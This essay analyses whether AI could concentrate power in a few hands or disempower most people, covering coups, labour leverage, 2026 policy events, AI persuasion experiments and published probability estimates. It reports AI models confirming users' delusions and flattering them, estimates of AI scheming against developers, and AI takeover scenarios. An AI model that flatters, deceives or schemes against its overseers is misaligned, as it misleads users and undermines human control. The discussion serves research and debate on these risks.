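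In a working democracy, government payments can depend more on people's votes than on their work. This is evidence against the crudest version of the argument from labour, in which governments look after people only because of what they produce. But this holds only while votes still count. Pensioners are a minority in an electorate full of workers, soldiers and officials, and anyone who abolished elections to cut pensions would have to defy all of them too.

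Rights for people without work are also quite recent. Until 1918, a British man who accepted poor relief generally lost his vote, on the theory that people living on public money shouldn't help decide how to spend it. Parliament changed the rule during the First World War, when it especially needed the working class. If nearly everyone lived on public money, the old rule would disenfranchise nearly everyone, so a society would be unlikely to apply it unless the owners of the machines alone made the laws.

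### How many people a coup takes

A small group can begin a coup. In 1967, about 120 soldiers drove into Accra, Ghana's capital, killed a leading general, seized the radio station and nearly overthrew the government. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Most soldiers typically take no part, so the outcome depends on the contest over expectations that Naunihal Singh described.

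French generals lost such a contest in 1961. They seized Algiers with some of the army's best regiments to stop President de Gaulle from granting Algeria independence. De Gaulle made a broadcast ordering soldiers not to obey them. Conscripts heard it on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate with their officers, and the revolt collapsed within days.

Rich democracies have rarely fallen. Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that no democracy with a higher average income than Argentina had in 1975 had ever fallen. Turkey has since cast doubt on this rule, although it was an elected president who damaged democracy there, after an army coup had failed. Democracy in South Korea, which is far richer, narrowly survived in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Members of parliament climbed fences to get in and voted to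 end martial law, while soldiers moved slowly and a commander ignored an order to drag the members out. Martial law lasted about six hours.

Wealth, habit and respect for the constitution helped to protect these countries, but in Seoul and Algiers they did so by influencing soldiers. An automated army would offer the same protection only if someone had designed it to hold back for the same reasons.

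### Leaders in earlier transitions

The argument that a few people could seize power depends heavily on how much a leader in AI could gain from a short head start. The economist Robin Hanson, whose blog Yudkowsky wrote for before starting LessWrong, has compared three earlier changes in how societies grew: from primates to human foragers, from foraging to farming, and from farming to industry. Early adopters gained each time, but he thinks they gained less with each transition because faster growth left them fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else. People also got better at sharing information, and a group that trades with its competitors is less likely to displace them.

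Inequality between large groups grew over the same period. Hanson measures it by how quickly groups become rarer as they get bigger:

N(S) ∝ S^(−α)

Here N(S) is the number of groups larger than size S, and a lower α means more inequality. If α is 2, groups ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, so big groups contain little of the total. If α is 1, they are only ten times as rare, and the big groups together contain as much as the small ones. Hanson puts α at about 2 for the sizes of families in earlier eras and about 1 for today's nations, cities and firms. For personal wealth, he puts it at about 1.4 and expects it to fall towards 1. Brands within a product type are often even more unequal, with an α below 1, so a few take most of the market. Even so, the largest market share was 75% in the data he cites, which cover more than a thousand brands.

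Hanson guessed that in a future economy of digital copies of human minds, no single person, firm, city or nation would hold more than about a third of the total for its category. This is a reasonable argument against expecting one company to own the world. It gives little reason to expect ordinary people to keep any influence, since three firms with a third each could leave everyone else with none.

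Three transitions are also a very small sample, and "smaller" advantages could still be enormous. Britain, the first country to industrialise, never came close to replacing the rest of humanity, but by 1913 it governed more than a fifth of the world's people, most of whom had no vote on British rule.

### Beyond the range of the evidence

Ross's model predicts that a new oil field causes only a small loss of democracy in a country with an average income of $8,000, and an even smaller loss in richer countries. This is partly because income itself favours democracy in the model and offsets some of the harm from oil. Applied to AI, the model would give the reassuring prediction that a wealthy democracy would become only slightly less democratic if its data centres became a new source of income.

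But Ross also discusses why richer countries tend to be more democratic. One explanation, which he takes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, is that development produces educated workers whose specialised skills give them bargaining power against elites. Labour-replacing AI would raise incomes while removing that bargaining power. If Inglehart is right, the comforting prediction relies on a connection between wealth and democracy that AI would break.

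The other comparisons have a similar limit, because each country lost one reason to share power with ordinary people but kept several others. Qatar's rulers can do without their citizens' taxes but need foreign workers and human guards. France no longer needs conscripts but still needs taxpayers. British pensioners depend on a state that younger people staff and fund.

These histories fit two quite different views. One is that institutions become strong enough in their own right that people would keep their rights even if nobody needed them for anything. The other is that a ruler is held back as long as he still depends on the people in at least one way. On this view, democracies have been able to lose forms of dependence one at a time without much harm, and would be in danger only when they lost the last one. Under either view, the French would keep their votes after 2001. The two views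 have different implications only for a country that could replace its workers, taxpayers and soldiers together, and no such country has ever existed.

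## What current events show

The arguments that AI will leave most people without power also include claims about the early stages of that change, and by autumn 2026 researchers could test some of those claims with measurements.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payrolls are an obvious place to look for signs that AI is starting to remove the need for human labour. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by how easily language models could automate their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

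Since 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and headcount changed more than base pay. The drop in hiring matches the first step that Drago and Laine predicted, but these figures don't show the dismissals they expected next, or the fall in pay that would follow if cheap AI set a ceiling on wages. The decline is limited to occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it as an aid, especially for experienced workers.

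AI may not be the cause, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it is. Some of the gap predates ChatGPT, it shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites newer papers that point to remote work, which makes junior staff more expensive to train. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the payroll study, call the AI diagnosis flawed. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap persists when they account for remote work, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

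Firms that use AI heavily don't seem to have stopped hiring beginners. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs of more than 21,000 American firms. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. This doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because thriving firms may both buy more software and hire more people.

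The figures for new graduates are mixed too. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed in the second quarter of 2026, and 42% were underemployed. Yet employers, who in the autumn had planned to hire 2.4% fewer people from the class of 2026, planned by spring to hire 5.6% more. The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to AI. In September 2023, as Employ America points out, only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, and graduates had been losing their advantage in the job market since the 2010s. By 2026 the Bureau's figure was around a fifth, partly because the Bureau had begun to ask about a wider range of uses.

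Labour as a whole has not lost its bargaining power. Firms employ more people than they did in 2022, and would lose a great deal if those people walked out. People looking for a first job are in a weak position because they have no labour to withhold. If firms keep hiring fewer juniors, experienced workers may become scarcer and more valuable for some years, so their bargaining power could rise before it fell. The payroll data therefore modestly support the economic half of the argument from labour, but provide no evidence about the political half, the claim that governments neglect people they no longer need.

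### Who can use the strongest models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, then its most capable model, but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The European Commission had to negotiate for access. It confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 June, according to the trade site PPC Land.

The next day, Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets the US government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before their public release. Fortune (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also encourages early access for some operators of critical infrastructure. In a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation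 (2026), a coalition urged Trump to publish the framework for these reviews and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

Each restriction had a sensible purpose, which was to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the same tools. But Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos, and even a body that regulates a market of 450 million people had to ask for access. This supports one premise of the argument about seizing power, that exclusive access can arise without anyone plotting to get it. A secret review process is also a poor check on a president, because outsiders can't tell what officials do with the models during their month of early access.

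Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suggest that power could be spread more widely. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. An earlier estimate was three months. The gap on Epoch AI's index of capabilities was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies with the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

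At today's pace, a four-month lead is too short to let a developer dominate others, but it would matter far more if capability began to double every month. The estimate is good evidence that no developer had a decisive lead among models that outsiders could test. It can't cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which most worry people who fear a coup. The highest-scoring open models in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which could stop releasing them. Anyone who downloads a model also needs chips to run it, so building a comparable AI workforce could take longer than the four months it takes to get comparable software.

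### What binds companies and governments

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists what each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that hears from both. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

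The accord has no legal force, although its measures could later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as telling companies to police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally" binding. When asked why the rules weren't tougher, he said that the chief executives "love" America. He also said a committee might oversee the industry, but The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* found it unclear who would sit on the committee or whether its decisions would carry any force.

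The accord's external auditors and independent directors resemble some of the safeguards Forethought wants against coups. But its controls concern dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and AI that accidentally breaks into other people's systems. None of the terms Hindustan Times lists limits what a president or chief executive may order an obedient AI to do, so the accord does little to prevent the concentration of power, even if every signatory complies.

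State law is firmer but narrow. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to protect employees who report dangers. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. This provides some of the disclosure that Forethought found missing in 2025. But the law doesn't require an independent audit, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for companies this large.

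A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested these relationships more severely. The department wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to give way by a deadline in late February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued. By the end of September,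 Anthropic's chief executive had signed the accord at the White House.

The American government was able to threaten a leading developer's business within a day, which makes it harder to believe that an AI company could soon overpower the state. The episode also illustrates Rose Hadshar's point that a president can go to another supplier unless the companies agree to refuse together. The courts restrained the government for a time, as defenders of existing institutions would expect.

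Anthropic's critics also argued, reasonably, that a private company that decides how an elected government may use its army has a kind of unaccountable power itself. Nobody in the dispute was attempting a coup, and the AI involved could not have replaced an army. The dispute is mainly relevant to who will write the rules for military AI, which in 2026 was decided through a contract negotiation backed by threats.

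### Changing people's minds

The third route to concentrated power in Hadshar's profile was epistemic interference, and one part of it now has good experimental evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, mostly for the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal, exchanged messages about it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human or AI. The table gives the average change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic.

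| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to answer with 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

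The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

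Most of the effect on attitudes had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could favour campaigns rich enough to afford the best systems. Even if every campaign has equal access, it could favour the suppliers, who decide which positions their models can be used to promote. But cheap persuasion might equally help small charities and activists. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people in a text conversation with a paid stranger, but much weaker evidence that it could keep a population loyal,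 since that would require repeatedly reaching people who don't want to talk to it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people seek out AI themselves, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used an AI classifier to look for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values.

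Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Some users repeatedly asked whether spies were following them, and the AI told them they were right. Others sent romantic messages that the AI had written word for word, and later complained that "it wasn't me". Signs that users' beliefs had actually become distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate because few people come back to tell a chatbot that it misled them.

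Moderate or severe potential for harm was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and was below 1% in software development. It appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, though the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users rated conversations with this potential for harm more favorably than average, which gives some support to Tom Davidson's worry that people might prefer AI that flatters them and that companies would then sell it.

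Sharma and colleagues measured what they call *situational* disempowerment, which differs from losing political power. By their definition, a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. A citizen of Qatar who understands her country's politics perfectly still can't vote out the emir. A man who has let a chatbot ruin his marriage may be disempowered in their sense, but he still has his vote and his employer still needs his work.

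Damaged judgement becomes a political matter when many people's errors lean the same way, or when voters can no longer follow what their government is doing. If assistants nudged a million people towards the same party, they might change an election. Private errors, such as wrongly believing that a former partner is a narcissist, wouldn't have that effect. The conversations in this study were mostly about private life, so they provide little evidence about whether assistants influence people's politics. But Sharma and colleagues suggest that economic and cultural work could drift away from what people want, even while people are still doing it, if those who work with AI produce more but express their own values less, and outcompete those who work without it.

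### Evidence to look for

The strongest economic evidence for the argument from labour would be the employment gap spreading to experienced workers while pay fell in jobs that AI can do. Even better evidence would be a government that raised most of its revenue from data centres and then cut spending on schools or ignored a large strike, because that would test the political half of the argument. If the gap for young workers closed while AI kept improving, the economic half would look weaker. If labour's share of income fell steeply but voters still won higher taxes on capital, the political half would be wrong even though the economic half was right.

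Evidence for the argument that a few people could seize power would appear before any coup. Signs would include open models falling a year or more behind closed ones, a company using far more capable systems internally than it sells, or an army buying weapons built to obey an office-holder even when the orders are unlawful. Binding audits that check AI systems for hidden loyalties would weaken the argument, as would several militaries refusing to put most of their AI under one command. A long period without a coup attempt would be only weak evidence against it, because the argument is about AI that doesn't exist yet.

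Gradual disempowerment is the hardest to test, because each step is supposed to look harmless. The best test may be whether people can reverse a step when they try. Suppose a parliament decides that human officials must again review every refused benefit claim. If the officials can still do the work and the rule is still in force after the next budget, people have kept control of that decision. If nobody at the ministry knows how to do the reviews any more, or foreign competition forces parliament to repeal the rule, that would be a real example of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

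## Surveys and stated probabilities: how widely the view is held

Nobody can run most of these tests yet, so estimates of how likely these futures are rely mainly on argument and judgement. A few people have stated probabilities, and researchers have surveyed larger groups about which AI risks they find likely or alarming. Expecting something ordinarily means thinking it more likely than not. Most of the published estimates are lower than that, and several are for a different outcome.

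### Fewer than 25 people

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the LessWrong user nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate, which Forethought's newsletter carried in November 2026, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve intent alignment.

To get the total, nonplus lists the main routes to such an outcome and gives each one a probability. Some of these probabilities are gut estimates, and others come from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make someone's opinions more consistent, but it adds no new data. Suppose a route needs four things to happen. Someone who gives each a 60% chance, once the earlier ones have happened, gets 13% for the whole route, while someone who gives each 40% gets less than 3%. Two people who differ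 modestly about every step can therefore differ fivefold about the result. Partly for this reason, the post gives wide ranges. It ends with the questions whose answers would most change its author's mind.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes to control by the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the threat and could act against it. Forethought's note on world government gives the same reason. The American government's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026 supports this reasoning, at least for companies no stronger than today's.

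In the autocracy route, the ruler has no democratic institutions to overcome at home, so estimating its probability is largely a matter of forecasting which country will lead in AI. Two LessWrong commenters disagreed about how much it matters which country leads. One thought concentrated power was close to certain if China won the AI race, and less likely if the United States did. The other replied that any country with a decisive advantage would treat the rest of the world according to its advantage and its needs, regardless of its identity or history. If the first commenter is right and an autocracy has a one-in-ten chance of winning, this route alone adds almost ten percentage points to the probability of concentrated power.

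The limit of 25 people is strict. The Politburo that the Chinese Communist Party chose in 2022 had 24 members and would just qualify, but the party's Central Committee, with about 200 full members, would not. Neither would a thousand families who owned all the robots, or automated institutions with nobody in charge. The remaining 77% includes these futures as well as healthy democracies, so someone could accept the 23% figure and still think that aligned AI will probably leave most people without power.

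### Allowing for the assumptions

The 23% applies only if both assumptions hold. To estimate how likely it is that superintelligence arrives, alignment succeeds *and* fewer than 25 people end up in control, we have to multiply:

P(all three) = P(superintelligence) × P(alignment succeeds, given superintelligence) × 0.23

The probabilities in the first two columns below are invented.

| Superintelligence arrives this century | Alignment succeeds, if it does | All three happen |
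|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 12% |
| 50% | 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 30% | 6% |

Multiplying 23% by a 90% chance of superintelligence and a 60% chance of solving alignment gives about 12%. The true chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control could be somewhat higher, because a small group might also take over with weaker AI, or with AI that obeyed the group only most of the time.

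The 23% is the figure for what would follow from solving alignment, while the 12% is the one to compare with the risk of a pandemic or an AI takeover. The last row shows how a pessimist about alignment can give a low overall figure without being at all hopeful about what powerful people would do with obedient machines. One EA Forum writer holds roughly this position, arguing that anyone who builds a superintelligence is far more likely to die along with everybody else than to gain a stranglehold on wealth and power, but worries about the stranglehold if that doesn't happen.

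If alignment research raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%, the overall chance of rule by fewer than 25 people doubles from 6% to 12%. In this example, the chance of such rule if alignment succeeds stays at 20%. The overall chance rises because somebody is more likely to control the AI.

### Other estimates

It is tempting to line up everyone's numbers and look for a consensus, but the people who gave them were estimating different things.

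| Who | What happens | Condition or period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence arrives this century and alignment succeeds | About 23% |
| A LessWrong commenter | Something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy | None stated | About 40% |
| The author of a 2026 post submitted to LessWrong | Ten entities or fewer control over 60% of the world's economic power, and democratic means can't reverse it | Within 20 years | 55–65% |
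| Christiano | AI systems take over | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | About 50% |

Tom Davidson guesses that complete human disempowerment despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either of its main alternatives. His estimate doesn't fit in the table because it is a ratio.

The commenter's 40% covers a much wider set of outcomes than nonplus's 23%, including a loss of democracy that later generations might reverse. The commenter also gave a 20% chance that AI systems would scheme against their developers, and about 10% that this would lead to a takeover once developers had taken precautions. The commenter was replying to somebody who thought that owners and politicians would stay aware of what AI was doing and could change course. The reply pointed out that AI companies already press ahead with a technology they call dangerous, and that governments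 do too little about climate change despite an overwhelming scientific consensus. This is a good reason to doubt that awareness is enough. But climate change mostly harms people other than the politicians in office, who might act faster if their own power were in danger.

The highest figure comes with a simulation. In it, AI companies' share of power grows with their technical lead, their market share and the value of the work they automate. Society pushes back in stages. People recognise mass unemployment as a crisis after about a year and a half, and laws follow about two and a half years later. Lobbying then weakens the laws:

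net response = strength of policy × (1 − capture)

Capture is the fraction of a policy's effect that lobbying removes. If a policy has a strength of 0.8 and lobbying removes 90% of its effect, the net response is 0.08. If lobbying could remove at most half, the response would be 0.4, five times as strong. In the author's main scenario, the last good chance to intervene passes around 2027. The companies reach a 60% share of power in about 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how fast AI displaces workers, and the net response is below 8% in all three cases.

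These results depend heavily on what the author assumes about lobbying. The evidence is that lobbying budgets have grown quickly, and OpenAI's rose sevenfold between 2023 and 2024. But a budget that grows sevenfold from a small base can still be small, and more spending doesn't guarantee more influence. The author concedes that the lobbying assumptions have the least evidence of any part of the model. The arithmetic also has problems. The author claims that the net response can turn negative, but the formula allows this only if lobbying removes more than 100% of a policy's effect. The author also assigns a total of 50% to four things that might prevent or change the outcome, such as early reform or an energy shortage. Unless some of these overlap or only delay the outcome, its probability can be at most 50%.

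The 55–65% is the author's own judgement after building the simulation, not one of its results, which are dates and levels of resistance. LessWrong also automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with the help of language models, so the post is poor evidence of what the site's members believe.

Paul Christiano's estimate concerns a world in which alignment has failed. In lectures in November 2026, he described a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world as humans do now. He said Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Christiano compared the chance of this to a coin flip if developers took the fastest and easiest path, but hoped the real chance was much lower because they wouldn't. He still called the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies, and stressed that nobody has a quantitative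 model or enough similar past events to calculate it.

A different number from the same month is easy to confuse with this one. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Patel, who co-wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, summarized Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is an estimate of what AI could do. An aligned system would overthrow a government only if somebody ordered it to, so the estimate is relevant to fears of human coups as well as of AI takeover.

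Someone can also think that aligned AI would probably produce an oligarchy and still consider AI takeover the more likely disaster. Suppose a person gives takeover a 50% chance, and permanent oligarchy a 60% chance if takeover doesn't happen. The overall chance of oligarchy is then 30%. A survey that asked only for the most likely catastrophe would record this person's answer as takeover, even though they expect aligned AI to leave most people without power.

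Some outsiders think estimating these probabilities is misguided. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes its title from the slang for a person's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. Its two authors have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims in the environmental movement, and say they have no special knowledge of AI. They distrust seemingly precise figures, and want people to examine how a disaster could happen and the assumptions behind the mathematics. Breaking an estimate down by route to disaster, as nonplus does, partly addresses their concern, although the inputs are still guesses.

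Their scepticism applies mainly to AI that acts on its own motives. They accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI that has no will of its own. This view is compatible with the fear that a few people will use obedient machines to take power, but it doesn't imply that the result would be permanent.

### What researchers have been asked

People who choose to publish their own estimates may be unusually worried or unusually confident. Surveys can avoid this problem, but they show how widely the view is held only if they sample effective altruists and rationalists and ask whether aligned AI would leave most people without power.

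The survey that came closest to sampling the communities' own professionals dates from August 2020. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, including staff of MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, as well as people at academic centres outside the two communities. Seventy-five (56%) replied. Respondents had to imagine that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and say which scenario was most likely to have been responsible. The options included a hostile superintelligence, the two kinds of failure in Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like", a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse.

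The respondents disagreed considerably, and most were very unsure of their own answers. Permanent rule by a small group wasn't one of the options. Someone worried about a coup might have chosen misuse, and someone worried about a slow loss of influence might have chosen one of Christiano's scenarios, so we can't separate these concerns from the rest. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers also don't show how likely the researchers thought one was.

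Clarke and colleagues advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and warned that the scenarios overlapped. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* objected that one question combined the danger of using AI too much with the danger of using it too little. The reply was that the two belonged together because humanity could have avoided either disaster by making different decisions about AI, but that the instructions should have made this clear.

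In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions about probabilities to a similar group, about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. One was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. This question excludes harm from aligned AI, such as a robot army that obeys a dictator, because the AI does what the person deploying it intends. The other question, about too little technical safety research, doesn't isolate that harm either. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a reader who had collected many such estimates cautioned that most aren't directly comparable, since people define the outcome differently and attach different caveats.

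AI researchers outside these communities have answered a more relevant question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those invited. They rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. Some 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% did so for AI worsening economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals.

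These large majorities don't show that most AI researchers expect either outcome to go as far as extreme power concentration. A person can be extremely concerned about something unlikely if it would be bad enough, and inequality could get worse without anybody losing the right to vote. High concern was also common across the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that more than half of the eleven scenarios received one of the top two ratings from more than half of the respondents. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, had the highest share of these ratings, at 86%.

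The survey also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The question combines disempowerment with extinction. It also refers to the whole species, so it is unclear how someone who expects a dozen humans to rule the rest should answer. A respondent who thought that future very likely could reasonably have answered 1%.

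More recently, *power centralization* has appeared as a separate item. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts from around the world rated 24 risks. They put power centralization among the five they expected to cause the most severe harm over the next five years, alongside dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. This is good evidence that concern about power has spread well beyond effective altruists and rationalists.

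But the experts weren't asked to assume that alignment would succeed, and five years is a short period for judging a harm whose worst feature is its permanence. They also judged all 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. Either the experts thought many of the risks would occur together, or they meant something much milder by "catastrophe" than the end of human self-government.

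Answers also depend on who responds. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2012–2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, while technical AI researchers gave about 7%. He adds that people who think the subject is silly may not reply. Familiarity with the arguments may also matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and reports a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. A researcher who has never distinguished an AI that obeys its owner from one that serves humanity can't give a considered answer about what would happen if only the first kind existed.

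### Expecting it and taking it seriously

None of these surveys shows that most effective altruists or most rationalists expect aligned AI to leave most people without power. The two that came closest to sampling the professional researchers in these communities covered other questions, and neither sampled the much larger number of people who read the forums, donate or attend meetings.

The best-known advocates mostly make a weaker claim. 80,000 Hours writes that advanced AI "could enable" far more extreme concentrations of power than any so far. Kulveit and colleagues call human disempowerment "a substantial risk". Dean Ball introduces his team at OpenAI as founded on the idea that, in the long run, concentration of power is the largest and most serious category of AI risk. This ranks the risks without giving a probability for any of them. Someone could hold any of these three positions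 and still think the outcome is less likely than not.

Others do expect aligned AI to leave most people without power. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* is one example. Many writers in these communities take the possibility seriously, and some think it the most likely result. It is unknown how many ordinary members agree with either group.

A survey could easily measure how widely the view is held. It could ask effective altruists and rationalists to suppose that AI reliably does what its controllers want, then estimate the chance that most adults in 2100 will have no real say over how their society runs. It should ask separately about rule by a small group and rule by nobody in particular, because people who give the same total might expect very different futures. It should also ask for these probabilities before asking how worried people are, so that nobody gives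 a high number just to show that they care.

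## How much attention such futures have received

The books, jobs and grants of effective altruists and rationalists show how much they have worked on these futures, but no survey shows how likely most of them think these futures are. Until 2025 they worked far more on the danger that people would lose control of AI than on the danger that a few people would keep control of it.

### What the influential texts assumed

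Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that a superintelligence should serve all of humanity. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew the facts. An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would estimate what everybody alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wished to be, and had developed together instead of alone. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

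Yudkowsky suggested that a wish 10% of people held strongly might outweigh a confused one that 60% held weakly, so this would not be a majority vote. He also suggested that stopping the AI from doing something should take less agreement than making it act. He was already revising these rules when he published them. The AI's first task would be to find out what arrangement people wanted, so they might end up with a constitution, a different kind of AI, or no superintelligence at all.

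Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. Suppose a man called Dennis thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky replies that nobody else has a reason to support Dennis, and that people who want the world for themselves still have to recommend a rule that doesn't mention their own names. He applied the same idea to imaginary al-Qaeda programmers, who could never persuade an atheist American to build an AI that served only Islam. The best advice they could give him would be to include everybody, and if that is good advice for him, they should follow it too.

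A fair-minded builder could follow this advice, but it wouldn't stop Dennis. Yudkowsky excludes projects like Dennis's before asking whether the others would have anything to fight over. He also expected that most people who chose foolish goals for an AI would make technical mistakes too, and would kill everybody instead of ruling them. People writing about aligned AI today worry about a builder who is both selfish and competent.

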